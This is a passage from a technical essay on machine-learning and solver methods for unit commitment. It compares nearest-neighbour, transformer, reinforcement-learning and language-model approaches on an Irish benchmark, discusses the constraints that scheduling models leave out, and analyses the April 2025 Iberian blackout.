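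The test system is the simplified Irish model from the first section, with perfect forecasts and no transmission lines. Besides its 51 thermal units, it has 15 hydroelectric plants, 13 batteries and a pumped-storage plant, and it treats all wind farms as a single source. The thermal units have a total capacity of 8,515 MW, 83 per cent of it from 24 mid-sized units. Their costs and limits are the same in every case, and only the demand, the weather and the units' starting states vary.

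The benchmark includes no reactor because Ireland has none, so the results don't show whether a learned scheduler would respect a 24-hour minimum stop, a minimum output that rises late in the fuel cycle or a limited stock of fuel. The nearest equivalent is in the version Pramita and O'Sullivan use, where two units can never switch off because their minimum output is more than they can ramp down in an hour. The benchmark is a better test for gas plants, whose start-up costs and minimum running times make up much of the scheduling difficulty. It represents wind only as a known reduction in demand.

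### Fixing the decisions that are nearly certain

Fritz and colleagues won the competition with a method that settles the easy on/off decisions by machine learning and leaves the rest to a solver. In their paper of September 2026, the learning part is simple. For each new case, the program looks up the 50 most similar cases in its training data, comparing demand, wind and solar output and how long each unit has already been on or off. It then estimates the probability that unit $g$ should be on in hour $t$ from what the solver did in those cases:

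$$\pi_{gt}=\frac{\sum_j u_{gt}^{(j)}/\rho_j}{\sum_j 1/\rho_j}$$

Here $u_{gt}^{(j)}$ is 1 if the unit was on in past case $j$ and 0 if it was off, and $\rho_j$ measures how different that case is from the new one. If there were three past cases, at distances of 1, 2 and 4, and the unit was on in the two closest, the probability would be 1.5 divided by 1.75, or about 0.86.

Each unit has a lower and an upper threshold. The program fixes the unit on for that hour if the probability is above the upper threshold, fixes it off if the probability is below the lower one, and otherwise leaves the decision open. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, the program would leave the decision in the example open, but with an upper threshold of 0.8 it would fix the unit on. The solver then finds the cheapest schedule that agrees with the fixed decisions, which is a much smaller problem.

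Most earlier researchers gave every unit the same thresholds. That treats all mistakes alike, although wrongly switching off a small, expensive unit may cost almost nothing and wrongly switching off a large one may leave customers without power. Fritz and colleagues instead set each unit's thresholds by the cost of the errors they cause:

1. The program starts with thresholds that fix almost every decision.
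2. It applies them to the validation cases, a fifth of the data that it kept out of training. For each case, a solver checks whether any schedule that agrees with the fixed decisions costs at most 1 per cent more than the best one.
3. If none does, the solver looks for the smallest groups of fixed decisions whose release would solve the problem. It collects up to ten alternative groups.
4. The program moves the thresholds just far enough to release one of the groups, and returns to step 2. It stops when every validation case passes.

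In step 4 it chooses the thresholds that leave the fewest decisions open, which are not always the closest together. If 40 per cent of a unit's probabilities lie between 0 and 0.1 and only 5 per cent between 0.2 and 0.8, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 leave far fewer decisions to the solver than thresholds of 0 and 0.1, even though they are further apart.

The results for 525 test cases show how much the thresholds matter. The times are averages.

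| Decisions fixed | Time (s) | Speed-up | Mean gap | Worst gap | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (solver alone) | 60.4 | 1 | 0.19% | 0.25% | 100% |
| All, on if the probability is at least 0.5 | 0.2 | 421 | 78.8% | 99.4% | 11% |
| Below 0.1 or above 0.9 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 2.73% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Below 0.01 or above 0.99 | 31.3 | 4.1 | 0.21% | 1.13% | 100% |
| Tuned to a 10% cost limit | 1.3 | 60.3 | 1.56% | 74.4% | 98.67% |
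| Tuned to a 1% cost limit | 4.7 | 20.8 | 0.48% | 6.63% | 99.81% |

Fixing every decision is very fast but almost useless, since only 58 of the 525 schedules were feasible. With the 1 per cent limit, the program fixes 79 per cent of the decisions on average and fails in one case. The mean gap of 0.48 per cent is better than it looks, because the solver alone has a gap of 0.19 per cent. The 1 per cent limit held for every validation case, but the gap reached 6.63 per cent in one new case.

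Fritz and colleagues calculate the gap as a share of the schedule's own cost, so a schedule with a gap of 96 per cent costs about 25 times the floor. Such costs probably come from the penalty on unserved energy rather than from fuel. A set of schedules with a mean gap of 2.73 per cent can therefore include a few that no control room could use.

The speed-up of 20.8 is the average of the ratios in the individual cases. Average computing time fell less, from 60.4 to 4.7 seconds per case, or about 13-fold. For a planner who wants 500 schedules, that means about 40 minutes instead of more than eight hours on the same machine. The longest run fell from almost 16 minutes to just over a minute and a half.

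For the competition, the team had used CatBoost, a method based on decision trees. With the same 1 per cent limit, it is faster, averaging 1.5 seconds, and its mean gap is 0.33 per cent. But it failed to find a feasible schedule in 10 of the 525 cases, while the method that looks up past cases failed in one. Every failure of the look-up method came from a conflict with a minimum on or off time, which a simple correction step could prevent.

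Results from one system may not hold for another. Fritz and colleagues also tested an earlier method that copies the complete on/off schedules of the 50 most similar cases, calculates the cheapest output for each schedule and keeps the best. Its inventors had reported that it was more than 200 times faster, with gaps that rarely exceeded 0.1 per cent, on much larger systems over 24 hours. On the Irish cases, it was 7 times faster than the solver, with a mean gap of 5.4 per cent.

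### Predicting a whole schedule and repairing it

A model can also propose every on/off decision at once and leave later steps to correct them. *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which finished fourth among 123 teams. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to process the demand, solar and wind output of all 72 hours together and give each thermal unit a probability of being on in each hour. In training, failing to switch on a needed unit is penalized 1.5 times as heavily as switching on an unneeded one, because a shortage makes the schedule infeasible, while a spare unit only makes it more expensive.

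The network predicted about 98 per cent of the on/off decisions correctly, but only 31.6 per cent of its schedules were feasible. Each schedule covers 51 units over 72 hours, or 3,672 decisions, so 98 per cent accuracy leaves about 73 mistakes. One mistake can make a schedule infeasible by breaking a unit's minimum running time. The network also doesn't receive the units' state at the start of the three days, which may explain some of the violations.

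The repair uses fixed rules rather than learning:

1. It lengthens each unit's on and off periods until they satisfy the minimum times. It then switches on the cheapest available units until there is enough capacity and ramping ability in every hour.
2. It switches off the most expensive surplus units where the minimum times allow, and checks with a quick dispatch calculation that the schedule still works.
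3. It looks at the first and last few hours of each running period. If the unit produces little more than its minimum there, the program shortens the period.

After these steps, all 500 test schedules were feasible, with a median cost 0.25 per cent above the solver's. The repaired schedule then becomes a warm start, a complete schedule that the solver takes as its first solution. Starting with a good schedule lets the solver drop more branches early. Za'ter and colleagues also hold fixed the decisions that the network predicted with the most confidence. The full process takes 1.46 per cent of the time the solver needs alone, and its median cost is 0.07 per cent above the solver's.

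In about a fifth of the cases, the full process found a cheaper schedule than the solver had. Both runs stop once they are within 0.25 per cent of the floor, so the solver's schedule can usually be improved on without beating the optimum.

The test may overstate the network's performance, because the training cases may closely resemble the test cases. Za'ter and colleagues made more than 420,000 training cases by slightly changing the competition's cases, and then tested the system on 500 of the competition's own cases. The fourth place is some reassurance, because EPRI scored the entries on cases that contestants had not seen. It is also hard to explain why only 77.6 per cent of the final schedules were feasible when the solver received the unrepaired schedule as a warm start and no decisions were fixed. A warm start doesn't remove any schedules from the search, so those failures must have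 another cause, such as a time limit or a difference between the solver's model and the feasibility check.

### Reinforcement learning

The systems above learn from schedules that a solver has already produced. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent instead makes decisions, receives a score for each one and gradually changes its behaviour to raise the total. Pramita and O'Sullivan tested this approach on the same cases in October 2026. They removed the hydroelectric plants and storage to simplify the problem, then used a solver to find the lowest cost the agents could have reached on the simplified version.

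An agent schedules one hour at a time, 72 times per case. The state is what it observes before each decision: the time, the net demand for the next 72 hours, which units are on and how soon each may start or stop. The action is a list of 51 requests, one per unit, to be on or off in the next hour. A separate calculation then sets each unit's output. The reward is the cost of the hour with a minus sign, so that cheaper hours score higher:

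$$r_t=-\frac{F_t+S_t+12{,}533\,e_t+500\,x_t}{100{,}000}$$

$F_t$ is the fuel cost and $S_t$ the start-up cost, both in dollars. $e_t$ is the unserved energy and $x_t$ the surplus output, both in megawatt-hours. Some agents trained on versions that also penalized running too many units.

Pramita and O'Sullivan tried two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, with several rewards and settings. Each PPO agent trained on about 13,900 three-day cases, drawn repeatedly from a set of 300. All the agents kept far too many units on, averaging between 25 and 33, while the solver's schedules needed 12.9. The agents' fuel and start-up costs were 39 to 64 per cent above the best.

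The simple merit-order rule needed no training and did much better, with costs 1.6 to 7 per cent above the best, or 10 to 24 per cent above when unserved energy is included. The rule switches units on until their capacity reaches net demand plus a chosen margin. Having no margin gives the lowest fuel bill but leaves 215 MWh unserved per case. When the cost includes unserved energy, the largest margin tested, 20 per cent, is the cheapest.

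### Why the agents kept spare units running

An agent has to try different actions to learn which ones work. For each unit, it calculates a probability of switching on, then chooses on or off at random using that probability. It makes the 51 choices independently, so it sometimes switches off a unit that the system needs. If that unit was supplying 100 MW, the mistake costs about 1.25 million dollars an hour. Keeping a spare unit on costs roughly 1,000 to 3,000 dollars an hour. At 2,000 dollars, a spare that can replace the missing unit is worth having whenever the chance of such a mistake exceeds 0.16 per cent. For the main group of PPO agents, the random choice differed from the preferred one in 27 to 43 per cent of open decisions.

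The spare units therefore protect against the agent's own random choices during training. After training, the agent takes the more probable option for each unit instead of choosing at random, but it has learned to keep the spare units on.

To test this explanation, Pramita and O'Sullivan first added random switching to the merit-order rule. The cheapest version of the rule ran 14.7 units without random switching, 22.4 when each free unit's decision had a 10 per cent chance of flipping, and 27.8 when the chance was 20 per cent. When the agents and the rule both switched units at random, the agents' costs were 16 to 63 per cent lower, so the agents had learned the problem they were practising on. This comparison somewhat favours the agents, because their random choices mostly affect doubtful units, whereas the rule's affect all units equally. In the most direct test, the researchers took an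 agent that ran only 15 units and trained it further with extra random switching, after which it ran between 17 and 19.

The explanation is convincing for PPO but incomplete. One group of PPO agents finished training with little randomness and still ran 26 to 27 units, where the calculation predicted 18 or 19. DQN agents added units even with almost no random switching. Pramita and O'Sullivan suggest, but did not test, that DQN evaluates each unit separately, so keeping any one unit on looks safe regardless of the others.

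Perfect forecasts also make the spare units look more wasteful than they would be in practice. When wind can fall short, some spare capacity is useful as reserve, but the benchmark's scoring does not count that value. A system is unlikely to need twice the fleet as reserve, but nobody has yet run these agents with uncertain forecasts.

### Imitation, then cautious fine-tuning

If exploration causes the problem, an agent that starts from good schedules should do better because it needs to explore less. Pramita and O'Sullivan first trained a network to copy the solver's decisions in the 300 training cases. Copying alone left an average of 2,453 MWh of demand unserved per case, because the network's small errors took it into situations that the solver's schedules never reach, where it had no example to follow.

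They then continued with reinforcement learning, using smaller changes at each step and no bonus for trying new actions. The agent added one or two units and nearly eliminated the shortages. The best version's schedules cost 2.6 per cent more than the solver's, or about 5 per cent more with unserved energy included, which is half the excess of the best merit-order rule. The cautious settings were essential, since in a related experiment with ordinary training settings, an agent that had copied the merit-order rule went back to running 23 to 25 units.

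The fine-tuned agent produces a schedule in 0.12 seconds, whereas the median solver run took 52 seconds. But in 29 per cent of cases it left at least 1 MWh of demand unserved, so it can't schedule a power system unless something checks and corrects its decisions.

The agent is more useful as a guide for a solver. Pramita and O'Sullivan fixed only its decisions to leave a unit off, because fixing units on had raised costs by 1.6 per cent in a trial. Depending on the confidence threshold, the solver became 3.8 to 8.5 times faster, and the average cost was 0.10 to 0.25 per cent above that of the best schedule found. At the most cautious threshold, the worst case was 1.1 per cent above, compared with 8.9 per cent when the same number of decisions came from the network that had only copied the solver. Training the agent on the results of its own decisions seems to have made its confidence more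 reliable. An agent trained from scratch was confident about only 5 per cent of its decisions, and fixing those made the solver slower.

Using the agent's schedule only as a warm start hardly shortened the search, because the solver still had to raise its lower bound on cost. Za'ter and colleagues, however, found that starting from a repaired schedule made the solver about 19 times faster, even with no decisions fixed. Their solver could stop at a gap of 0.25 per cent, while Pramita and O'Sullivan's had to reach 0.1 per cent, which may account for much of the difference. A warm start is still valuable when time is short. With a limit of 100 seconds, the solver's schedules averaged 2.4 per cent above the best known without a warm start, 0.07 per cent with the agent's schedule and 0.10 per cent with the merit-order rule's. An operator who mainly wants a good schedule by a deadline could therefore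 get most of the benefit from the rule.

| Method | Who makes the on/off decisions | Speed-up | Extra cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz and colleagues, 1% limit | model fixes 79%, solver the rest | 20.8 | 0.48% mean gap | 99.81% |
| Za'ter and colleagues, full process | model and repair propose, solver finishes | about 68 | 0.07% median | 100% |
| Pramita and O'Sullivan, agent alone | agent | about 430 | 2.6% mean, 5.2% with unserved energy | 71% |
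| Pramita and O'Sullivan, agent and solver | agent fixes some units off, solver the rest | 3.8–8.5 | 0.10–0.25% mean | not given |

These results consistently show that a model working with a solver produces much better schedules than the same model alone. The figures can't be used to rank the methods, though. Fritz and colleagues compared their method with Gurobi, while the others measured their speed-ups against HiGHS, a free solver that is generally slower and so easier to beat. The agents' version of the problem also leaves out the hydroelectric plants and storage.

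### Tests on networks

A real system operator also has to keep every transmission line within its limit, even after a line or a power station fails. This version of the problem is called security-constrained unit commitment. System operators solve it several times a day, so a model can learn from their past solutions. In *Artificial Intelligence for Improved Grid Operations and Planning*, Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, describes its method for solving the problem about 12 times faster than conventional methods. MISO tested an early version, and the laboratory calls the tests successful. This is closer to practice than anything in the EPRI competition. But Argonne gives no figure for the extra cost, and the 12-fold speed-up is for the current method and may not apply to the version MISO tested.

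### Language models as schedulers

General-purpose language models are not trained on a particular system's schedules, so they might help where few past cases exist. In *Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unreliable to ask a language model for a complete schedule, so they ask it for a short list of decisions that are almost certain and let Gurobi make the rest.

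Their program gives GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each unit's limits and the demand for 24 hours. It may also include the most similar past days and their schedules. GPT-4o returns a list in which each entry fixes one unit as "on" or "off" for one hour. The program limits the number of entries per hour and instructs GPT-4o to fix fewer when in doubt. It then checks that the remaining units can still meet demand. The program doesn't give GPT-4o information about transmission lines or ramp rates, which the solver handles.

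On a standard test network with 73 connection points, GPT-4o's list cut the solver's time from 1,149 seconds to 172, making it 6.7 times faster, and raised the cost by about 0.3 per cent. The choice of decisions matters, because in one example fixing a tenth of them at random slowed the solver to 3,005 seconds and raised the cost by 6.1 per cent. When GPT-4o had no past schedules to look at, it still made the solver 6 times faster, but the cost rose by 2.2 per cent. With past schedules, the speed-up was greatest on the network with the most generators, where the solver ran 7.3 times faster, taking 112 seconds instead of 823.

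It is less clear that the task needs a language model. On the 73-point network, a method that copies decisions from similar past days took 558 seconds, more than three times as long as with GPT-4o. On the network with the most generators, it took 131 seconds, compared with 112 with GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues count only the solver's time, not the wait for GPT-4o's answer. That wait hardly matters when the solving time falls by a quarter of an hour. On the smallest network, where solving time fell from 5.9 to 3.4 seconds, it could cancel out the saving.

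A language model can also write the scheduling program itself. *FrontierOR* (2026) tests twelve models on 180 large optimisation problems from research journals, including a form of unit commitment with uncertain conditions. Each model reads a description in ordinary language and writes a complete program, which may call Gurobi. A checker that the model can't see then tests the program's solutions. A program succeeds on a case if its solution is feasible, is at most 1 per cent worse than an expert-checked reference, and takes no longer to find.

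The best model, Claude Fable 5, succeeded in 39 per cent of cases. Its programs ran without crashing in 99 per cent of the tasks, but gave feasible solutions in only 69 per cent of the large cases. Missing or wrong constraints were among the most common errors across the models. Letting a system of AI agents test and revise each program, with 20 attempts per problem, raised the success rate on the 50 hardest problems from 51 to 78 per cent. These figures combine all kinds of problem, so they don't show how well the models handle unit commitment. The newest model in the test dates from August 2026, and later models may well do better.

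A program that runs but omits a limit is particularly dangerous in scheduling, because its output looks like any other schedule. The benchmark detects such errors because experts had already written a correct checker. A utility that asks a language model for a new scheduling program would have to write its own checker.

### What a solver behind the model guarantees

When a model fixes some decisions, it adds constraints to the problem and removes none. Wang and colleagues prove what follows from this. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of schedules that satisfy the original constraints and $\mathcal{F}_M$ those that also agree with the fixed decisions. Since $\mathcal{F}_M$ is part of $\mathcal{F}$, every schedule the solver returns satisfies all the original constraints, however poor the model's choices were. The best cost can only stay the same or rise:

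$$\min_{x\in\mathcal{F}} C(x)\;\le\;\min_{x\in\mathcal{F}_M} C(x)$$

The guarantee on cost is weaker because the solver's floor now applies only to the smaller problem. Suppose the best schedule costs 1,000,000 dollars, but the fixed decisions rule it out and the best remaining one costs 1,050,000. The solver may report a gap of 0.2 per cent when the true excess is 5 per cent. Finding the true gap requires a floor for the original problem. Fritz and colleagues took theirs from a full run of the solver, which in daily use would cancel the time saved. The relaxed problem, in which units can be partly on, gives a floor much faster, but that floor is lower and may make a good schedule look worse than it is.

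If the fixed decisions contradict one another, no schedule can satisfy them all, and the solver reports this. The software can then release them and solve the full problem, which takes longer but does no other harm. If the model allows unserved energy, the solver may give no such warning, because it can return a schedule that leaves some demand unmet as a valid solution with a very high cost. The software therefore has to check the unserved energy as well as whether the solver found a schedule.

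The guarantee also depends on keeping the original constraints. *Learning Constraint Surrogate Model for Two-stage Stochastic Unit Commitment* (Javadi, Kargarian and Naraghi-Pour, 2025) replaces all the line limits in each hour and wind scenario with a single learned constraint. This cut computing time by 46 per cent on one test network and 31 per cent on another, and changed the cost by less than 1 per cent. But the learned constraint classified 99.72 and 99.88 per cent of operating conditions correctly, so a schedule can satisfy it and still overload a line. Someone therefore has to check the schedule against the real limits.

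Even with every original constraint in place, the guarantee covers only the constraints someone has written down, as they are written. A schedule within 0.1 per cent of the best cost in the Irish benchmark could still overload a line or leave no margin for a wrong wind forecast. A subtler example is the constraint error that Tang found, which the package's developers have since fixed. A model could have learned the error's effects from the training schedules, and a solver using the same package would have repeated the error.

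## What the model leaves out and operators may know

The argument for having experts check a solver's recommendations starts from the constraints that its model may leave out. It rests on three premises:

1. A recommendation can satisfy its model and still be unsafe or costly in reality.
2. Operators have the knowledge that the model lacks and can apply it in time.
3. Their changes improve results on balance.

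All three have to hold. If only the first did, a utility would know its schedules were flawed but have no reason to expect its operators to fix them. The next section covers how well operators' changes work. Engineers can more easily test whether a schedule can meet all its constraints and still fail, because they can compare the schedule with what then happened on the grid.

### What a feasible schedule can get wrong

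Electricity spreads over every route between a power station and its customers, and more of it takes the easier routes. Suppose two lines connect the wind farms in the three-block day to the city, each can carry 400 MW, and the shorter one takes two-thirds of the flow. The schedule with a flexible reactor uses 740 MW of wind at night, which would put 493 MW on the shorter line and exceed its limit. To stay within that limit, the wind farms can send only 600 MW, even though the lines' combined capacity is 800 MW. If the reactor is on the city's side, it has to produce 300 MW instead of 160 MW, which adds $11,200 to the cost.

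System operators also plan for the loss of any single line or power station, under a rule known as N-1. If the shorter line fails, all the power moves to the longer one, so the safe limit is 400 MW of wind and the extra cost rises to 27,200 dollars. Even a schedule that follows this rule can fail when two things go wrong in quick succession. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes such a case. A broken wire took a 400-kilovolt (kV) line out of service. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the system fell unexpectedly and other lines became increasingly overloaded.

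Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage nearby and a shortage lowers it. Power lines both produce and absorb reactive power. The net amount a line produces is roughly

$$Q=BV^2-3XI^2$$

where $V$ is the voltage, $I$ the current, and $B$ and $X$ are properties of the line. With typical values, a 100-kilometre line at 400 kV absorbs about 130 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) when it carries 1,000 MW. When it carries only 200 MW, it produces about 50 Mvar. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up, and something nearby has to absorb the surplus. Reactive power travels badly over long distances, so a unit at the other end of the country is little help. A model that only adds up megawatts treats the two units as interchangeable.

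Inertia has a similar problem, because it depends on which units are on rather than on how much they produce. Two gas units at half output have twice the inertia of one identical unit at full output. If the grid has to survive a sudden loss $\Delta P$ without its frequency falling faster than $R$, the schedule must satisfy

$$\sum_g H_gS_gu_{gt}\ge\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2R}$$

where $S_g$ is the capacity of unit $g$. For a loss of 3,000 MW and a limit of 1 hertz per second, the units that are on need 75,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy between them.

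A reactor's limits change with its fuel cycle and recent changes in power, so a schedule based on outdated limits can be impossible to carry out. If the reactor in the three-block day can only reduce its output to 400 MW one night, instead of 160 MW, operators have to curtail another 240 MW of wind at short notice.

With gas, the total for the day can be sufficient while the pressure is not. The flow through a pipe depends on the pressures at its two ends:

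$$q^2=K\,(p_{\text{in}}^2-p_{\text{out}}^2)$$

In the three-block day, the gas plant burns about 14,840 MWh of gas. A pipeline that can deliver 620 MWh an hour can supply 14,880 MWh over the day, so it passes a check on the daily total. But the plant needs 1,273 MWh an hour during the eight-hour evening. If the pipeline has stored 3,000 MWh by the start of the evening, its pressure falls too low after about four and a half hours.

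Recent faults matter because a scheduling model usually assumes that every start succeeds. Suppose the gas plant had trouble starting last week, and engineers would need two hours to fix another failure. Starting it two hours before the daytime block costs 32,000 dollars, because its minimum output displaces free wind. Without that margin, a failed start would leave 200 MWh of demand unserved, which costs about 2.5 million dollars at the Irish benchmark's penalty. The early start is worth the cost if the chance of failure exceeds 1.3 per cent, but a model that assumes no failures will never schedule it.

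### What it takes to write these limits down

Modellers can include a simple version of every one of these limits. The full versions are more expensive.

| Missing limit | Simple version | Extra computing | What the simple version can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | a cap on each line's flow, before and after each single failure | large, though software can add caps only where needed | two failures in quick succession |
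| Voltage | a minimum number of voltage-controlling units in each area | almost none | units that don't respond as expected |
| Inertia | a minimum amount of stored energy | almost none | a grid that splits in an unexpected place |
| Reactor core | a minimum output and a limit on power changes, updated by plant staff | small | a test that overruns, or xenon from an unplanned power change |
| Pipeline pressure | a daily gas allowance for each group of plants | almost none | low pressure at the evening peak |
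| Recent faults | a higher chance of failure for the unit | large, because the solver has to plan for several outcomes | a fault that nobody has reported |

A grid with 1,000 lines and 1,000 possible single failures has 24 million line limits over 24 hours. Most don't affect the schedule, so the software can solve the problem without them, check for overloads, add the limits that the schedule breaks and solve again. Javadi and colleagues saved time by using learned line limits, which suggests that this process still takes a noticeable amount of time.

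The full voltage equations multiply voltages at different places together and include sines and cosines. With these equations in the model, a solver can no longer use the fast linear calculations it relies on to rule out combinations of units. System operators therefore usually schedule with a simpler model and check the voltages afterwards. The equations for pipeline pressure also include squares, which modellers can approximate with short straight segments. For 50 pipes, 24 hours and ten segments per pipe, one common method adds 12,000 on/off variables, compared with 19,296 in a whole case of the Irish benchmark.

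Some of the difficulty lies in identifying options and estimating risks, rather than in computing. NESO's *Skip Rates Behind Active Thermal Constraints* (2026) measures skipped offers by working out which units behind a full transmission line could have done the same job more cheaply. It leaves out actions taken for voltage and inertia, because they are usually very local and don't fit within a defined area. NESO calls it "very challenging" to identify the alternatives to such an action, even afterwards. A model can also use the probability that a unit will fail, but after a recent fault, someone has to estimate that probability from one strange noise or two bad starts.

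### The reactors that RTE kept on

A generator's schedule can make sense for its owner but not for the grid, as happened in France in the spring and summer of 2025. EDF can change its reactors' schedules until one hour before delivery, after which RTE takes over to balance the system. EDF wanted to stop reactors in the south-west because demand was too low, but RTE required them to stay connected.

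If a 900 MW reactor has to stay on at its 180 MW minimum through a day when the price averages zero, its output costs 43,200 euros at 10 euros per megawatt-hour and earns nothing. That money is wasted if only EDF's costs are counted. But RTE also considers the stability of the local network, to which most wind and solar plants contribute little. EDF finds that RTE has to impose unplanned nuclear output more and more often.

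RTE had the missing information and the reactor's control room did not, so a reactor operator could have checked every figure in EDF's schedule without finding a mistake. Once RTE has made its request, EDF can easily include it by fixing the reactor's on/off variable at 1, which makes the scheduling problem slightly smaller.

RTE's requests to keep reactors running show that EDF's schedule was incomplete, but new equipment on the network might do the same job for less money. RTE compensates EDF for keeping the reactors on, and EDF argues that this makes RTE weigh the payments against the cost of such equipment. RTE has begun consultations on changing the contracts, and EDF fears tighter limits on when it can schedule outages and changes to what it earns for voltage control. EDF therefore has a commercial reason to stress the burden of these requests.

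### The schedule before the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, at 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, even though the schedule had enough energy and reserve. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the final report of a 49-member expert panel. The panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, weak voltage control and generators that disconnected, but not AI.

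The Spanish government's report describes how Red Eléctrica, Spain's system operator, built that schedule. Red Eléctrica started from the results of the day-ahead market, where prices averaged 18.50 euros per megawatt-hour and were zero or negative around midday, so few owners of gas plants had a reason to run them. It then changed the schedule to meet technical needs that the market does not cover. It limited renewable output in some provinces to protect lines, scheduled gas plants for reserve, and scheduled ten units, three nuclear and seven combined-cycle gas, to control voltage. The ten units were spread over eight zones because voltage has to be controlled locally, and two of them were in the south-west.

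At 19:47 on 27 April, the owner of one of the south-western units declared it unavailable because of a fault. Less than an hour later, Red Eléctrica arranged for another unit to stay on, but only for some hours of the night and early morning. That unit disconnected at 9:00. Red Eléctrica told the government's committee that voltages had been normal, that it expected enough voltage control for the following hours, and that the area had run without trouble on similar numbers of units on several days in late March and April.

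Red Eléctrica had expected 12 thermal units with a duty to control voltage to be running at midday, including units running for other reasons. At 12:30 there were 11: four nuclear, six gas and one coal. There had not been so few on any other day in 2025. Other safety margins looked comfortable. More than 7,000 MW of additional output was available within about 15 minutes, and Red Eléctrica (2025) reports that inertia was above the level ENTSO-E recommends.

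### How the voltage rose

Voltages began to swing noticeably at about 10:30. Power and voltage were also oscillating, rising and falling rhythmically. Five small oscillations died out before noon, the first at 5:49. The first large oscillation started at 12:03 and lasted almost five minutes, with voltage swings of more than 30 kV at two substations in Extremadura. A second followed at 12:19. According to the government's report, voltages on the transmission network did not exceed their upper limit before 12:30.

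Operators followed an agreed procedure to calm the oscillations. They cut exports to France to 1,000 MW in two steps and set the direct-current link with France to a fixed flow. Between 11:08 and 12:25 they also reconnected ten 400 kV circuits. These measures reduced the power on each line, and lightly loaded lines push voltage up. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) concludes that the measures stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which was still within limits.

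The operators also had shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power and are unrelated to nuclear reactors. They disconnected eight coils when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, then connected five when it rose again. From 12:18 they asked power companies how soon another unit in the south could start. The fastest was a gas plant that could start in an hour and a half because it had stopped at 9:00 and was still warm. At 12:26 Red Eléctrica confirmed that the plant would run from 14:00.

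From 12:32 the voltage rose at an almost steady rate. At the Olmedilla substation it went from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds. Spanish rules made the rise harder to stop, because they required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, the limit in those rules, a plant that reduces its output by 500 MW absorbs about 100 Mvar less. Its lines also carry less power and produce more reactive power. Both effects raise the voltage, which can make more plants disconnect.

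At 12:32:57 a transformer connection in Granada tripped, removing 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing 165 Mvar. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. Automatic systems then cut off customers, as designed, to stop the frequency from falling. This reduced the load on the lines further and may have raised the voltage even more, and by 12:33:30 the system had blacked out.

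About 58 per cent of the coils' capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch the coils by hand, so they could not connect the rest in time.

### What the parties dispute

Red Eléctrica blames plants that broke the rules. It says its schedule assumed that every unit would meet its obligations. In its simulation of the incident, Spain stays connected to France if the units required to control voltage do so. The government's report partly supports this. Several thermal units absorbed less reactive power than Red Eléctrica expected, and some produced it when the voltage was already high. The one remaining unit scheduled for voltage control in the south showed no visible response to the voltage. No company reported that its thermal units had behaved differently from other days.

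According to Power Magazine, the expert panel found that several large generators reached the required reactive output less than 75 per cent of the time. But the rules did not say how quickly a generator had to respond, and a company that fell short paid no penalty.

EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, stresses that the schedule had a record low number of voltage-controlling units and that Red Eléctrica did not replace one that became unavailable. Both companies own power plants in Spain and benefit if the system operator is blamed, but the government's report confirms both points about the units. EPRI also argues that the operators' measures addressed the oscillations but not their cause, and asks why nobody started hydroelectric plants, which can connect much faster than gas plants.

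The investigators also disagree with some owners about whether plants disconnected too early. Red Eléctrica measured 418 kV on the grid side in Granada just before the connection tripped, well below the 435 kV limit. The owner of the connection replied that its protection had worked correctly, because the voltage on its side of the transformer was more than 10 per cent above normal. The government's committee considers the data consistent with an early trip.

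These disputes remain open. apd.cat's *Blackout of 28-A* reports that Spain's regulator, the CNMC, has opened about fifty disciplinary cases, including one against Red Eléctrica and one against the company that runs the Almaraz and Trillo nuclear plants. The CNMC thinks the suspected violations alone would not explain the blackout.

There is less room for dispute about inertia. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the British research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. A scheduler who had added only an inertia constraint would have got more conventional units, but they would not necessarily have been in the south or controlled voltage well.

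Both accounts of the blackout support the first premise. According to Red Eléctrica, it scheduled enough units, but they did not deliver the response it relied on. The companies say it scheduled too few. In either case, the number of scheduled units was a poor measure of what mattered physically, which was how much reactive power they would absorb, where and how fast.

### A better model or a human check

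The strongest objection is that these cases call for better models rather than human checks on the output. A constraint in a model applies at every hour, and engineers can inspect and test it. Most of the remedies after the blackout are of this kind. The panel wants system operators to plan enough fast-acting reactive power for rapid voltage changes and to set suitable alarms, according to Enlit, an energy industry publication. Spain changed its rules in June 2025 to let renewable plants help control voltage, according to a statement by trade associations in Strategic Energy. Red Eléctrica has also been scheduling more units that control voltage since the blackout.

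The objection is even stronger because people were already checking. Red Eléctrica used expert judgement, based partly on experience of similar days, when it decided to let the replacement unit stop at 9:00. On the morning of the blackout, operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. EPRI warns that so many changes can make the state of the system harder to understand and can outpace software that reassesses the grid every five or ten minutes. Faster automatic switching of the coils would probably have helped more than another person in the control room.

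A solver applies only the constraints it is given, so someone has to notice when one is missing. In Spain, there were signs in the days before the blackout of 28 April. According to Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, engineers at Comillas University in Madrid, abnormal voltages disconnected ten railway substations, a refinery in Cartagena and four solar plants on 22 April. Voltages were abnormal again on the 24th. A speaker in Spain's Congress of Deputies said that companies including Iberdrola had warned Red Eléctrica about strange voltages and oscillations in the days before the blackout and that same morning. The schedule for 28 April could have taken these signs into account only if someone had turned them into a requirement for more units.

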